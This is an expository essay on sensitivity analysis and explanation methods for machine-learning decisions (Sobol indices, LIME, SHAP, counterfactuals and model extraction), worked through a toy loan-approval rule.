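If we code refusal as 0 and approval as 1, the variance of the lender's decisions is 0.567 × 0.433 = 0.246. If we fix income and let savings vary, the share of approvals is 0 below an income of 42, one half from 42 to 50, and 1 from 50 upwards. The variance of that share is 0.212, so the first-order index for income is 0.212/0.246 = 0.86. If we fix savings instead, the share of approvals is 63.3 per cent inside the 10–30 band and 50 per cent outside it. Its variance is 0.0044, so the first-order index for savings is 0.02. The remaining 0.12 comes from the interaction between income and savings.

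Savings therefore look almost irrelevant across the space. Yet they account for five sevenths of the scaled distance from our applicant at (40, 6) to her nearest approved point at (42, 10), contributing 4/8 = 0.5 while income contributes 2/10 = 0.2. Both results are correct because most people in the space have incomes below 42 or above 50, where savings can't change the decision, but she is close to the strip where they can.

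*Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) recommends the first-order index for finding the input whose exact value, if known, would reduce the output's variance most, and the total index for deciding that an input is irrelevant. The total index is 0.98 for income and 0.14 for savings, which is too high to discard savings. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, use a formula that makes these numbers easier to interpret. Before it is divided by the output's variance, the total index is half the average squared change in output when one feature gets a new random value. For a yes/no decision, that is half the chance of a reversal. Giving a random applicant a new random savings value reverses the decision 6.7 per cent of the time, and a new random income reverses it 48 per cent of the time.

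We can calculate the lender's indices exactly because we know the rule. For an unknown model, analysts often use a sampling scheme developed by Andrea Saltelli, which *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) sets out:

1. Draw two independent lists of N inputs, A and B.
2. For each feature i, make a further list Cᵢ by copying B and replacing its values of feature i with those from A.
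3. Run the model on all the lists, which takes N(d + 2) queries.
4. Compare the outputs for A and Cᵢ, which share only feature i, to estimate the first-order index. Compare B and Cᵢ, which differ only in feature i, to estimate the total index.

Suppose a row of A has income 47 and savings 22, and the matching row of B has income 44 and savings 35. The model approves the first and refuses the second. Replacing B's income with A's gives (47, 35), which the model still refuses, but replacing B's savings with A's gives (44, 22), which it approves. The analyst computes the indices from thousands of such comparisons. If the model's output is partly random, the analyst also has to run each input several times and average the results.

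| Design | Queries | With 2 features | With 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, k = 5 values | 1 + d(k − 1) | 9 | 81 |
| Full grid, k = 5 values | kᵈ | 25 | about 95 trillion |
| Morris, r = 10 paths | r(d + 1) | 30 | 210 |
| Sobol, N = 10,000 | N(d + 2) | 40,000 | 220,000 |

Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, estimate that it can take about 10,000 model calls to get one input's index to within 10 per cent. Measuring each pairwise interaction separately raises the number of model calls to N(2d + 2), according to *Global sensitivity analysis based on Gaussian-process metamodelling for complex biomechanical problems* (2022). A bank can probably run 220,000 queries on its own credit model in minutes, but an outsider who has to submit an application for each query can't.

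### Response curves

A response curve shows whether more of a feature helps or harms, unlike an index, which reduces the feature's influence to one number with no direction. To draw the curve, the analyst varies one feature across its range for one person, holds the rest fixed and plots the output. This is a one-at-a-time test drawn as a line, which *midr* (2025) calls a *ceteris paribus* curve. An *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) plot shows many people's curves, and their average is the *partial dependence* curve.

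| Approval as savings vary | Savings below 10 | Savings 10–30 | Savings above 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with income 40 | no | no | no |
| Applicant with income 45 | no | yes | no |
| Applicant with income 55 | yes | yes | yes |
| Average over all incomes | 50% | 63.3% | 50% |

The bottom row is the partial dependence curve, and its modest bump doesn't match any individual applicant, because savings make no difference for most applicants and decide the outcome for a few. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) explains that parallel curves on an ICE plot mean the feature has the same effect on everyone, while curves that diverge or cross indicate an interaction. It also warns that differences between curves can come from noise or overfitting, and that too many curves make the plot unreadable.

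Averaging can even hide a feature's effect completely. If more savings helped half the applicants and harmed the other half equally, the partial dependence curve would be flat. In *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025) show that the variance of the partial dependence curve equals the numerator of the first-order Sobol index, so the index is zero exactly when the curve is flat. They propose taking the standard deviation of each person's curve and then averaging the results, so that opposite effects can't cancel.

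For savings in the lender's model, their measure is 0.067, exactly the standard deviation of the partial dependence curve, because no two applicants' curves move in opposite directions. Palar and colleagues also measure how much the standard deviations of the applicants' individual curves vary, which here is 0.17. A spread so much larger than the average suggests that savings matter greatly for a minority of applicants.

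### LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP, usually presented as explanations of single decisions, both compute their feature attributions from perturbed inputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to a complicated one near a single case. For a text, LIME removes random sets of words, runs the classifier on each shortened version, and gives more weight to versions closer to the original. It then fits a weighted sum of a limited number of words to the classifier's outputs, and the coefficients are the explanation.

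One classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

The size of the neighbourhood can change a LIME explanation. In a simplified version for the lender, the analyst draws inputs evenly from a square around (40, 6) and fits a straight-line formula to the decisions. If the square extends 1 unit each way, every input gets a refusal and both coefficients are zero. At 5 units, the coefficient is 0.016 for savings and 0.013 for income. If the analyst uses the whole space from the Sobol calculation, the coefficient is 0.024 for income and exactly zero for savings. The savings coefficient is zero because the pocket lies in the middle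 of the savings range and a straight line can't rise and then fall.

Ribeiro and colleagues recognise that a linear formula may not fit a model that bends sharply near the case, and suggest reporting how well it fits. That check would help here, since the formula for the 5-unit square explains only 12 per cent of the variance. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also warns against overlooking the sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

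SHAP divides the difference between one person's output and the average output among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the method from game theory, where Shapley values share out the proceeds of a joint venture. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in a set S have the person's own values and the others vary. With M features, the attribution to feature i is

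φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. This is the average change from adding feature i, over all the orders in which one could add the features.

Our applicant's output is 0 and the average is 0.567, so the SHAP attributions must sum to −0.567. If income is fixed first, at 40, the average falls to 0, and fixing savings then changes nothing. If savings are fixed first, at 6, the average falls to 0.5, and fixing income then lowers it to 0. Averaging each feature's effect over the two orders gives attributions of −0.533 for income and −0.033 for savings. Savings receive only 6 per cent of the total, although they make up most of the nearest change that would get her approved.

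Twenty features form about a million sets, so Lundberg and Lee's *Kernel SHAP* samples the sets and fits a weighted sum as LIME does. It weights the sets so that a fit to all of them would give the exact Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive form with three properties they considered desirable, none of which concerns what a person would need to change.

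*An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) compares SHAP with Morris screening on a simulator of human physiology. Both methods gave largely the same top three inputs. The paper still treats SHAP only as a secondary check, because Morris screening measures how the simulator responds to deliberate changes, while the paper's SHAP analysis describes a second model fitted to the simulator's results.

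Lu and Borgonovo (2025), in *Combining Counterfactuals and Sensitivity Analysis*, start from a counterfactual and divide the change in output among the features and their interactions. For our applicant's move from (40, 6) to (42, 10), neither the extra income nor the extra savings changes the output alone, so the method attributes the entire change to their interaction. This shows her that making only one of these two increases would not help, which neither her counterfactual nor her SHAP values make clear.

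### What the tests measure about shape

Perturbation tests can measure several properties of the decision regions directly.

| Property | Comparison | Result for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the boundary along a line | Neighbouring inputs on the line | With savings of 6 and income in steps of 1, the decision changes between 49 and 50 |
| Size of a region | Share of random inputs inside it | 1,000 inputs usually put the approved share within 3 points of 56.7% |
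| Monotonicity (more of a feature never harms) | Pairs in which only that feature rises | At an income of 45, raising savings from 30 to 35 loses approval |
| Interaction | A joint change against the separate changes | The model approves (42, 10) but refuses (42, 6) and (40, 10) |

One pair of inputs is enough to disprove monotonicity or to prove that features interact. Tests provide much weaker evidence that a model is monotonic or that its features don't interact. Even if a thousand pairs show no harm from higher savings, higher savings may still do harm above a level that none of the pairs crossed.

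### Inputs that no applicant would have

Changing features independently can produce combinations that no real person has. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy among patients makes men as likely as women to be recorded as pregnant. The training data contain no pregnant men, so the model's predictions for them depend on how it happens to extrapolate.

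*Permutation importance* shuffles one feature's values among the people in the data and measures how much the model's errors grow. In one simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features, five of them with equal weights. When two of those five were strongly correlated, permutation importance ranked that pair above the other three for random forests and neural networks, and often above a feature whose true weight was 20 per cent larger. It ranked the features correctly for linear models. A linear model of the correct form extrapolates well to regions without data, but the flexible models' predictions there were unreliable.

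Borgonovo and colleagues found a more extreme case in a dataset of Boston house prices, using a linear regression with interaction terms. SHAP attributed 448 to the property tax rate for a house that the model valued at 6.0. To calculate this, SHAP ran the model on combinations far from any real house, and the model predicted a price of about −1,000 for one of them. Extrapolation had little effect on the random forest, so the effect depends on the model as well as the test.

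Their remedy is to shuffle only the part of a feature that the other features can't predict. This lowered a zoning variable's importance in the housing regression from about 220 to 0.72. The *accumulated local effects* method instead takes small steps near real cases and adds up the results. Scholbeck and colleagues suggest computing elementary effects only where the training data are dense.

These remedies also change what the test measures. In Hooker and Mentch's example, the correct restricted importance of each correlated feature is about 0.03, against 0.17 when all the features are independent, because each correlated feature adds little to what the other conveys. A low value therefore doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature. The unrestricted version, in its idealised form, is zero only if the model doesn't depend on the feature, so it is more useful to an auditor checking for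 a forbidden input. Scholbeck and colleagues acknowledge the related argument that extrapolated outputs are accurate facts about the model, but question the value of explaining a model's behaviour on inputs where it reflects nothing real. For a lender, that value depends largely on whether it could ever receive an application with such inputs.

*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) explains that Sobol indices are no longer shares of the variance when inputs are dependent. *Shapley effects* apply the Shapley formula to variance instead of to one person's output, and *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) notes that they always add up to 1. For the lender's independent features, they split the interaction equally, giving 0.92 to income and 0.08 to savings.

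### Range, thin regions and cost

The choice of range can reverse a ranking. If the analyst tests only incomes near the threshold, from 40 to 52, savings become more important than income under exactly the same rule:

| Incomes tested | Share approved | First-order index, income | First-order index, savings | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 80 | 56.7% | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 40 to 52 | 50.0% | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

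A sensitivity index is nearly meaningless without the range over which the input was varied. Analysts can repeat the test over several ranges and report all the results, or match the range to the people whose decisions are in question.

Even a test that varies everything jointly can miss a small region. If a region occupies a share q of the space, N random inputs all miss it with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. Fifty inputs would miss the lender's pocket about 3 per cent of the time. For a region that fills one part in 10,000, it takes some 30,000 inputs to reduce the risk of missing it to 5 per cent. Evenly spread sequences of points leave fewer gaps than random draws, and Iooss and Lemaître report that they can sometimes reduce the computation needed to estimate Sobol indices by a factor of ten. But they can still miss a region smaller than the remaining gaps.

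To reduce the number of queries, analysts can fit an *emulator*, a fast approximation of the model, and test that instead. For the materials model, Francom and Nachtsheim matched the Sobol indices from two million direct runs with an emulator fitted to 1,000 runs. Direct methods needed tens of thousands of runs to become more accurate than the emulator. But that model's output was continuous, whereas a decision jumps from refusal to approval. An emulator fitted to decisions may smooth over a narrow range of inputs where the decision differs, so it's safer to emulate the model's score if the analyst has access to it.

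Even so, Iooss and Lemaître put the limit for quantitative methods at a few tens of inputs. Scholbeck and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to screen the features with a method that needs few queries, then use more query-intensive methods on those that remain. In a flood model with eight inputs, Iooss and Lemaître used 45 Morris runs to identify three that had no influence and fixed them before further analysis. On the lender's rule, the four-level screening would have discarded savings, and a later Sobol analysis, however large, would have held savings fixed.

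## What has been proved about what each method reveals

In the best case, a single counterfactual reveals a model's entire decision boundary. Suppose a model adds 3 times feature a to 4 times feature b and approves totals of 12 or more. The input (1, 1) has a total of 7, so the model refuses it. Under ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest approved input is (1.6, 1.8), exactly 1 unit away. The shortest route from a point to a straight line meets the line at a right angle. The boundary must therefore pass through (1.6, 1.8) and run perpendicular to the step (0.6, 0.8), and only one line does both:

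0.6a + 0.8b = 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 2.4.

Multiplying by 5 gives 3a + 4b = 12. Anyone who receives this counterfactual and knows that the model refused (1, 1) can predict the model's decision on every other input.

Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, prove that this works with any number of features. The recipient must know that the model is linear and that the counterfactual is exactly the nearest one, and the distance must be smooth, as straight-line distance is. The result covers logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, because its boundary is also flat.

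Wachter's distance, which adds up absolute changes, is not smooth. If both features have the same scale, the nearest approved input under that distance is (1, 2.25), which changes only b, so b must count for at least as much as a. But many lines through (1, 2.25) would give the same result, including b = 2.25, which ignores a. A second counterfactual can identify the line, because two points determine it. The nearest approved input to (0, 0), for example, is (0, 3), whereas starting from (1, 0) would return (1, 2.25) again. With p features, Otto and colleagues need p + 1 well-chosen queries, so a twenty-feature model takes 21 queries instead of one. The distance that produces more readable explanations therefore reveals less of the model, which may suit a lender who wants to keep its formula secret.

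Some lenders might prefer a *robust* counterfactual, which lies a safe distance inside the approved region, but this does little to protect the formula. With a margin of 0.5, the applicant at (1, 1) would receive (1.9, 2.2). The direction is still (0.6, 0.8), and someone who knows the margin can move back 0.5 along that direction to find the boundary. Otto and colleagues show that robustness doubles the number of queries needed, because the recipient also needs the model's decision on each starting input.

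A perturbation test can do as well on a linear model if it records scores. For example, three queries that return totals of 7 at (1, 1), 10 at (2, 1) and 11 at (1, 2) are enough to calculate that the weights are 3 and 4. The test does much worse if it records only decisions, because it fixes its inputs in advance. It then needs about a thousand evenly spaced inputs to locate the decision boundary to about a thousandth of the range being searched. An analyst who can choose each input after seeing the last decision can reach the same precision by halving the interval that contains the boundary ten times.

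### Curved boundaries, networks and trees

If the decision boundary is smooth and distance is measured in a straight line, the step from an input to its nearest counterfactual meets the boundary at a right angle, even if the boundary is curved. Each counterfactual therefore gives a flat approximation to the boundary at one point. In *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) work out how quickly the approximation to the whole boundary improves as counterfactuals are added.

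Their most precise result assumes the approved region is *convex*, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. With n counterfactuals from random inputs and d features, the share of inputs on which the reconstruction disagrees with the model shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d−1)) once n is large. With two features, doubling the number of counterfactuals cuts the disagreement to about a quarter. With 21 features, halving the disagreement takes about a thousand times as many counterfactuals.

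Few models have a convex approved region, but the boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces. Dissanayake and Dutta divide the decision space into cells so small that the boundary is flat within almost every cell it crosses. One exact counterfactual in each of those cells is then enough, and the chance of recovering the whole boundary from n random inputs is at least

1 − k(1 − v)ⁿ.

In the formula, k is the number of cells that the boundary crosses, and v is the smallest share of inputs whose nearest counterfactual falls in any one of them. If k is 100 and v is 0.001, a 95 per cent chance of success requires about 7,600 counterfactuals. Nobody knows k or v for a real network in advance, so an analyst can't use the formula to decide when to stop.

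It does show that the difficult parts of the boundary are those nearest to very few people. In the original lender's rule, the ceiling on savings is one such part. If applicants are spread evenly over incomes of 20 to 80 and savings of 0 to 40, only about 7 per cent of them would receive a refusal whose nearest counterfactual lowers their savings, and so reveals the ceiling. The explanations for fifty random applicants would still miss the ceiling about 3 per cent of the time.

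Dissanayake and Dutta also tried reconstruction in practice. They trained substitute models on 400 queries to neural networks that predicted income, reoffending or credit risk. An earlier method treated counterfactuals as ordinary approved cases, but training tends to push the boundary away from its examples, so the substitute's boundary ended up in the wrong place. For counterfactuals, Dissanayake and Dutta penalised the substitute only when its score fell below the threshold. Their substitutes agreed with the original on 94 to 99 per cent of test cases, compared with 89 to 92 per cent for the earlier method. How much plausible counterfactuals revealed depended on the method that produced them. On home-equity credit data, substitutes trained on 200 queries reached 96 per cent agreement with the original when the queries returned either nearest counterfactuals or the nearest approved record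 in the data, but only 82 per cent when they returned counterfactuals from CCHVAE.

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) describes a method that recovers decision trees and forests exactly. The method takes the centre of a region of inputs and asks for the nearest counterfactual within that region. It then cuts the region at each of the counterfactual's values that differs from the centre's, and repeats this on the parts. A region with no counterfactual needs no further cuts, because every input in it receives the same decision.

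The original lender's rule is a small decision tree, so the method works on it. Using the same ranges and the scaled distance from the first section:

1. The centre, (50, 20), gets an approval. The nearest refusal has an income just under 42, so the method cuts there.
2. The part with incomes below 42 has no counterfactual. Every applicant in it gets a refusal.
3. The centre of the other part, (61, 20), gets an approval. A nearest refusal has an income just under 50 and savings just over 30. The method cuts at an income of 50, then cuts the lower-income part at savings of 30.
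4. Two of the three new regions have no counterfactual. In the third, with incomes from 42 to 50 and savings up to 30, the nearest refusal to the centre has savings just under 10.
5. After a final cut at 10, neither part has a counterfactual.

That takes eight counterfactual queries and finds the exact edges of the pocket and the ceiling. The table in the first section took twenty runs to show roughly the same shape.

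The comparison favors counterfactuals, though, because each of those eight queries needs a solver that can find the exact nearest counterfactual inside a chosen region or prove that there isn't one, and few applicants have access to such a solver. The worst case also takes far more queries, since a tree that divides the space like a chessboard needs at least one query per square, and ten features with three cuts each make more than a million squares. Khouna and colleagues also found that two older attacks, which train a substitute model on whatever counterfactuals they receive, did better with DiCE's imperfect counterfactuals than with exact ones, probably because the imperfect ones were more varied and did not all lie next to the boundary.

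### When an explanation rules anything out

The reconstruction results assume a lot about the model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask what an explanation reveals when the recipient knows very little about the model. They start with every function that the model could be, given the recipient's background knowledge. The prediction for the recipient's own case eliminates some of these functions, and the explanation may eliminate more. They call the explanation *informative* if, for a large enough random sample of other inputs, there is some chance that it rules out a set of outputs on that sample that the prediction alone allowed.

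This is a weak requirement, because an explanation only has to rule out a single pattern in a tiny neighbourhood. Many explanations still fail to meet it. Whether a counterfactual meets it depends on whether it is exactly the nearest counterfactual and whether the recipient knows a limit on the model's slope (a function with such a limit is called *Lipschitz*).

| What the recipient knows about the model's score | Any point that changes the decision | Exact nearest point |
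|---|---|---|
| It is differentiable (it has a slope everywhere) | Not informative | Informative |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | Informative if the recipient also learns the point's score | Not covered by the theorem |

An exact nearest counterfactual is informative because no closer input can receive a different decision. If the nearest approved input is 5 units away, every input less than 5 units away is refused, so the recipient learns the decision for a whole ball of inputs. The theorem doesn't cover exact counterfactuals under a slope limit, but the same argument applies whenever this ball is larger than the one the limit already guarantees.

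A point that merely changes the decision does not guarantee such a ball. If we know only that the lender refuses (40, 6) and approves (42, 10), the approved region could be a tiny area around (42, 10), surrounded by refusals. Differentiable functions and decision trees of unlimited depth can fit any finite set of points, so knowing one more point rules out nothing about the rest. Even the nearest counterfactual that changes only one feature does not guarantee a ball, because a search along the axes examines a vanishingly small part of the space.

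A slope limit changes this. Suppose a counterfactual scores 0.12 above the threshold, and the score can change by at most 0.04 per unit of distance. The score can't fall to the threshold in less than

0.12 / 0.04 = 3 units,

so the decision stays the same for every input less than 3 units away. An applicant who nearly reaches the recommended values now knows how nearly is good enough. The limit also helps with minimality. If she currently scores 0.10 below the threshold, no approved input can be closer than 0.10/0.04 = 2.5 units, so she can tell how much shorter a better counterfactual could possibly be. Neither calculation works for a lender whose score jumps, as a decision tree's does. For trees, the corresponding knowledge is a limit on depth, which also makes any decision-changing point informative.

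Günther and colleagues point out that practical searches rarely guarantee the nearest point, so most applicants receive the less informative kind of explanation, which gives neither a score nor a limit on the slope.

More explanations don't solve the problem either, because Günther and colleagues prove that if one decision-changing point is uninformative for a class of functions, so is any finite number of them. This is compatible with Dissanayake and Dutta's success in reconstructing networks from a few hundred counterfactuals. A recipient in Günther's framework may rule out a function only if it is impossible, not because it is contrived, whereas Dissanayake and Dutta measured how well their reconstructions agreed with actual trained networks on typical cases. Günther and colleagues leave a version based on probabilities for later work. Until someone supplies one, their theorem is a good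 reason not to treat a counterfactual as a guarantee about neighbouring cases, though counterfactuals may still be evidence about them.

### What attributions leave out

Feature attributions are no more informative in this framework. SHAP values are informative for trees only when the depth is limited. A gradient, which gives the model's slope at one input, is informative only when there are limits on both the slope and how quickly it can change.

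Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether someone can use an attribution to tell which of two ways a model behaves near a particular input, such as whether its score rises or falls as income increases. Their theorem covers attributions with two properties. *Completeness* means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. *Linearity* means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does *Integrated Gradients*, which adds up slopes along a path from a reference input.

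For any test that uses only such an attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate,

where each rate is for the model on which the test does worst. A person who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would do equally well. The theorem assumes that the average includes some inputs outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the model could be any function that behaves as specified inside it and bends freely outside. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this, but linear models don't.

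If income is a model's only feature, SHAP's attribution to income is the person's score minus the average score. Suppose an applicant scores 0.5 and would score higher with more income. If the average score is 0.3, her income has an attribution of +0.2. If the model gave higher scores to applicants whose incomes are far from hers, raising the average to 0.7, the attribution would be −0.2, even though the model's scores for incomes near hers had not changed.

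The same thing can happen within a single model. Two applicants to the original lender both have an income of 45, but one has savings of 7 and the other has savings of 33. The lender refuses both, and each has a SHAP value of −0.283 for both income and savings. Their nearest counterfactuals, (45, 10) and (45, 30), show that the first applicant needs 3 more in savings and the second needs 3 less.

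A worst-case theorem may not describe typical models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of one-feature curves with randomly drawn coefficients, they proved that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, and tested whether attributions could identify the better direction in which to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. These results are strong evidence against reading a positive SHAP value as advice to increase a feature, but not against using SHAP to divide up a score, which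 is what Lundberg and Lee designed it to do.

Retraining a model can reverse the ranking of two correlated features, even when the new model fits the data as well as the old one. A single ranking can't match both models unless it leaves those two features unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a general version of this result, with a proof checked in the Lean proof assistant.

Attributions of a score can also miss what determines a decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue that a feature with a large weight may have no effect on the decision. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is 50 per cent or more. The risk starts at 10 per cent. A large loan adds 30 percentage points. A short credit history and a missed payment add 50 points if an applicant has both, and nothing if she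 has only one. An applicant with all three has a risk of 90 per cent. Compared with a customer who has none of them, her SHAP values are:

| Feature | SHAP value for the risk | Risk if only this feature changes | Decision then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large loan | 30 points | 60% | Refuse |
| Short credit history | 25 points | 40% | Approve |
| Missed payment | 25 points | 40% | Approve |

The loan has the largest weight, but its size never affects the decision, whatever the other two features are, so asking for a smaller loan would not help the applicant. Fernández-Loría and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs whose change reverses the decision, where changing only some of them would not. By that definition, the decision has two explanations, her short history and her missed payment, and neither includes the loan.

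Computing the SHAP values from the decision instead of the risk would correctly give the loan zero and the other two features one half each. But those two features would also get one half each if the lender refused anyone with *either* problem, and the applicant would then have to fix both. This supports Fernández-Loría and colleagues' second objection, that weights can't show how features combine to produce a decision, even when they are calculated from that decision.

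### Why similar people can get different advice

Counterfactuals also have a weakness, because a small difference between two applicants can produce a large difference in the advice they get. Suppose two people with an income of 40 apply to the original lender. One has savings of 3.7, and her nearest counterfactual is (42, 10), at a distance of 0.99. The other has savings of 3.5, which puts that point 1.01 away, so his nearest counterfactual is (50, 3.5). A £200 difference in savings therefore means that she is advised to save more and he is advised to earn a lot more.

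A better search wouldn't remove such jumps. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some models, any method that gives each person a single direction either sometimes gives a direction that doesn't help a person whom another direction would help, or gives advice that jumps between nearly identical people. The paper treats the step from a person's input to a counterfactual as one such direction, so the theorem covers counterfactuals as well as attributions.

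The problem arises even in a simple model, such as one whose score is x². Suppose a person wants to raise the score by 1 and can change x by at most 2. Moving right is enough for anyone at −0.75 or above, since moving 2 units right from −0.75 raises the score from 0.5625 to 1.5625. By symmetry, moving left is enough for anyone at 0.75 or below. A useful explanation must therefore be negative below −0.75, where only moving left works, and positive above 0.75, where only moving right works. If the explanation varies smoothly with x, it must equal zero somewhere in between, and a person there receives no direction even though both directions would work.

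A nearest counterfactual always gives a useful direction if one is within reach, so for some models its advice has to change abruptly between nearly identical inputs. Suppose a model refuses every input inside a circle and approves the rest. Two people who are almost at the same point, but on either side of the centre, get advice to move in opposite directions.

Fokkema and colleagues show that the jumps disappear if the approved region is convex, because each person then has only one nearest approved input. A linear model's approved region is convex, but the original lender's isn't, because its pocket sticks out from the side. When the two aims conflict, they prefer useful advice to smooth advice, which seems right for someone who needs a loan. They also suggest giving each person a set of directions instead of one. Both applicants above would then receive both routes, and the gap of £200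 would make almost no difference.

### Does one instance explain anything?

In *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021), Adam White and Artur d'Avila Garcez draw on the philosophy of science to argue that a counterfactual instance alone is not a satisfactory explanation. They think an explanation also needs an equation that supports the instance by showing how the features produce the output.

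The theorems partly support them. How much an instance explains depends on what its recipient already knows. Without background knowledge, an approval at (42, 10) implies nothing about (45, 35), which the lender refuses. But for the model with the boundary 3a + 4b = 12, one instance is enough to determine the equation if the recipient knows that the instance is the nearest and that the model is linear.

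Adding an equation can mislead an applicant, because nobody can write a large network's true equation in a form she could use, so she would get an approximation. For example, LIME's straight-line formula around (40, 6) fitted poorly and gave savings a positive coefficient, which would encourage her to save past the ceiling. A valid counterfactual doesn't have this problem, because the model does approve the stated input. A single counterfactual can also be enough for an applicant to check whether a clerk's typing error caused a refusal. White and d'Avila Garcez's argument is much stronger when the applicant wants to understand the rule, or to act on advice that she may not be able to follow exactly.

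### What more queries buy

Perturbation tests have the same limit. A differentiable function can match a thousand recorded inputs and outputs and still vary arbitrarily between them. Günther and colleagues' argument against decision-changing points therefore applies equally to perturbation tests. Fokkema and colleagues' theorem applies only if the analyst reduces the results to a single direction for each person, because a full record can include several routes.

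Random sampling avoids part of the limit because it estimates only an average. As with the lender's rule, a thousand random inputs usually give an estimate of the approved share within 3 percentage points of its true value, and using four times as many halves the error. This holds for any model and any number of features, because the guarantee depends on choosing the inputs at random, not on the model's shape. But the average can't show whether a particular applicant's neighbour would get the same decision.

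Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model directly, instead of using attributions, to find out whether a feature matters near an input, such as one person's data. This helps if there is a limit on how fast the score can change as the feature changes. Suppose the score changes by at most 0.04 per unit of the feature, and the analyst wants to detect any effect of 0.04 or more within a range of 10 units. If an effect that large occurs anywhere in the range, every value less than 1 unit away must also show some effect, so at least a tenth of the range does. Testing 29 random values from the range then gives a 95 per cent chance of finding an effect. The test never raises a false alarm, because any change in the score proves that the feature matters.

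Bilodeau and colleagues show that when features have to vary together, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and that no method can do much better in the worst case. They estimate that checking ten features at once for a 1 per cent change in output, with a detection rate above 90 per cent, takes roughly 20,000 queries on a model whose slope is at most 1.

The number of queries needed to search for hidden approvals grows in the same way. Suppose the slope limit is 0.04, distance is the largest change in any feature, and the analyst wants to be certain of finding any input that scores at least 0.12 above the threshold. Every input within 3 units of such an input is also approved, so testing the centre of every cell 6 units wide is enough. If each feature has a range of 60 units, the search takes 10 queries for one feature, 100 for two and 10²⁰ for twenty.

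## Computer experiments on whether counterfactuals hold up

To test counterfactuals on models that people train in practice, researchers generate them for many cases and run several checks on each one. Five checks are common, and a counterfactual can do well on one but badly on another.

### Five checks and how they conflict

The table applies the checks to three possible answers for the applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 6. It assumes that past customers at (45, 15) and (52, 20) got approval, that her income and savings could each differ from the plan by up to 1 unit, and that retraining moves the left edge of the pocket from an income of 42 to 43.

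| Check | Metric | (42, 10) | (50, 6) | (44, 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query the model again | Does the decision change? | yes | yes | yes |
| Measure the change | Scaled distance | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| | Number of features changed | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Compare with real data | Distance to the nearest approved customer | 0.93 | 1.63 | 0.23 |
| Perturb the counterfactual | Share of nearby points that get approval | 25% | 50% | 100% |
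| Retrain the model | Does the new model approve? | no | yes | yes |

The nearest counterfactual, (42, 10), does worst on the last two checks. It is at a corner of the approved region, so most small deviations from it lead to a refusal. The safest and most realistic counterfactual, (44, 14), is also the most demanding.

Over many cases, validity is measured as a success rate. Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, compared search methods on five datasets. Their own genetic search and the one in DiCE found a counterfactual every time. Nelder–Mead, an older general-purpose method, succeeded in only 3 to 14 per cent of cases when the model was a random forest, but the counterfactuals it did find were about as close as those from the best method. Average distances include only the successes, so a search that fails on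 every hard case can still have a good average. Querying the model again to check each counterfactual also matters, because another method, LORE, sometimes gave rules that didn't change the decision when Virgolin and Fracaros applied them.

The distance measure divides each numerical change by the feature's range, counts any change of category as 1, and averages over the features. The overall score gives equal weight to this average and the share of features changed, and lower scores are better. With an income range of 60 and a savings range of 40, (42, 10) scores 0.53 and (50, 6), which changes only income, scores 0.29. The income-only change therefore ranks better, although it is larger by distance alone.

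A counterfactual's distance from real data should be judged against how far apart real cases usually are. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) divide the distance from a counterfactual to the nearest real case with the desired outcome by the distance from that case to its own nearest neighbour with that outcome. The counterfactual is an outlier if the result is above 1. Of the three answers in the table, only (50, 6) is an outlier, with a result of 1.23.

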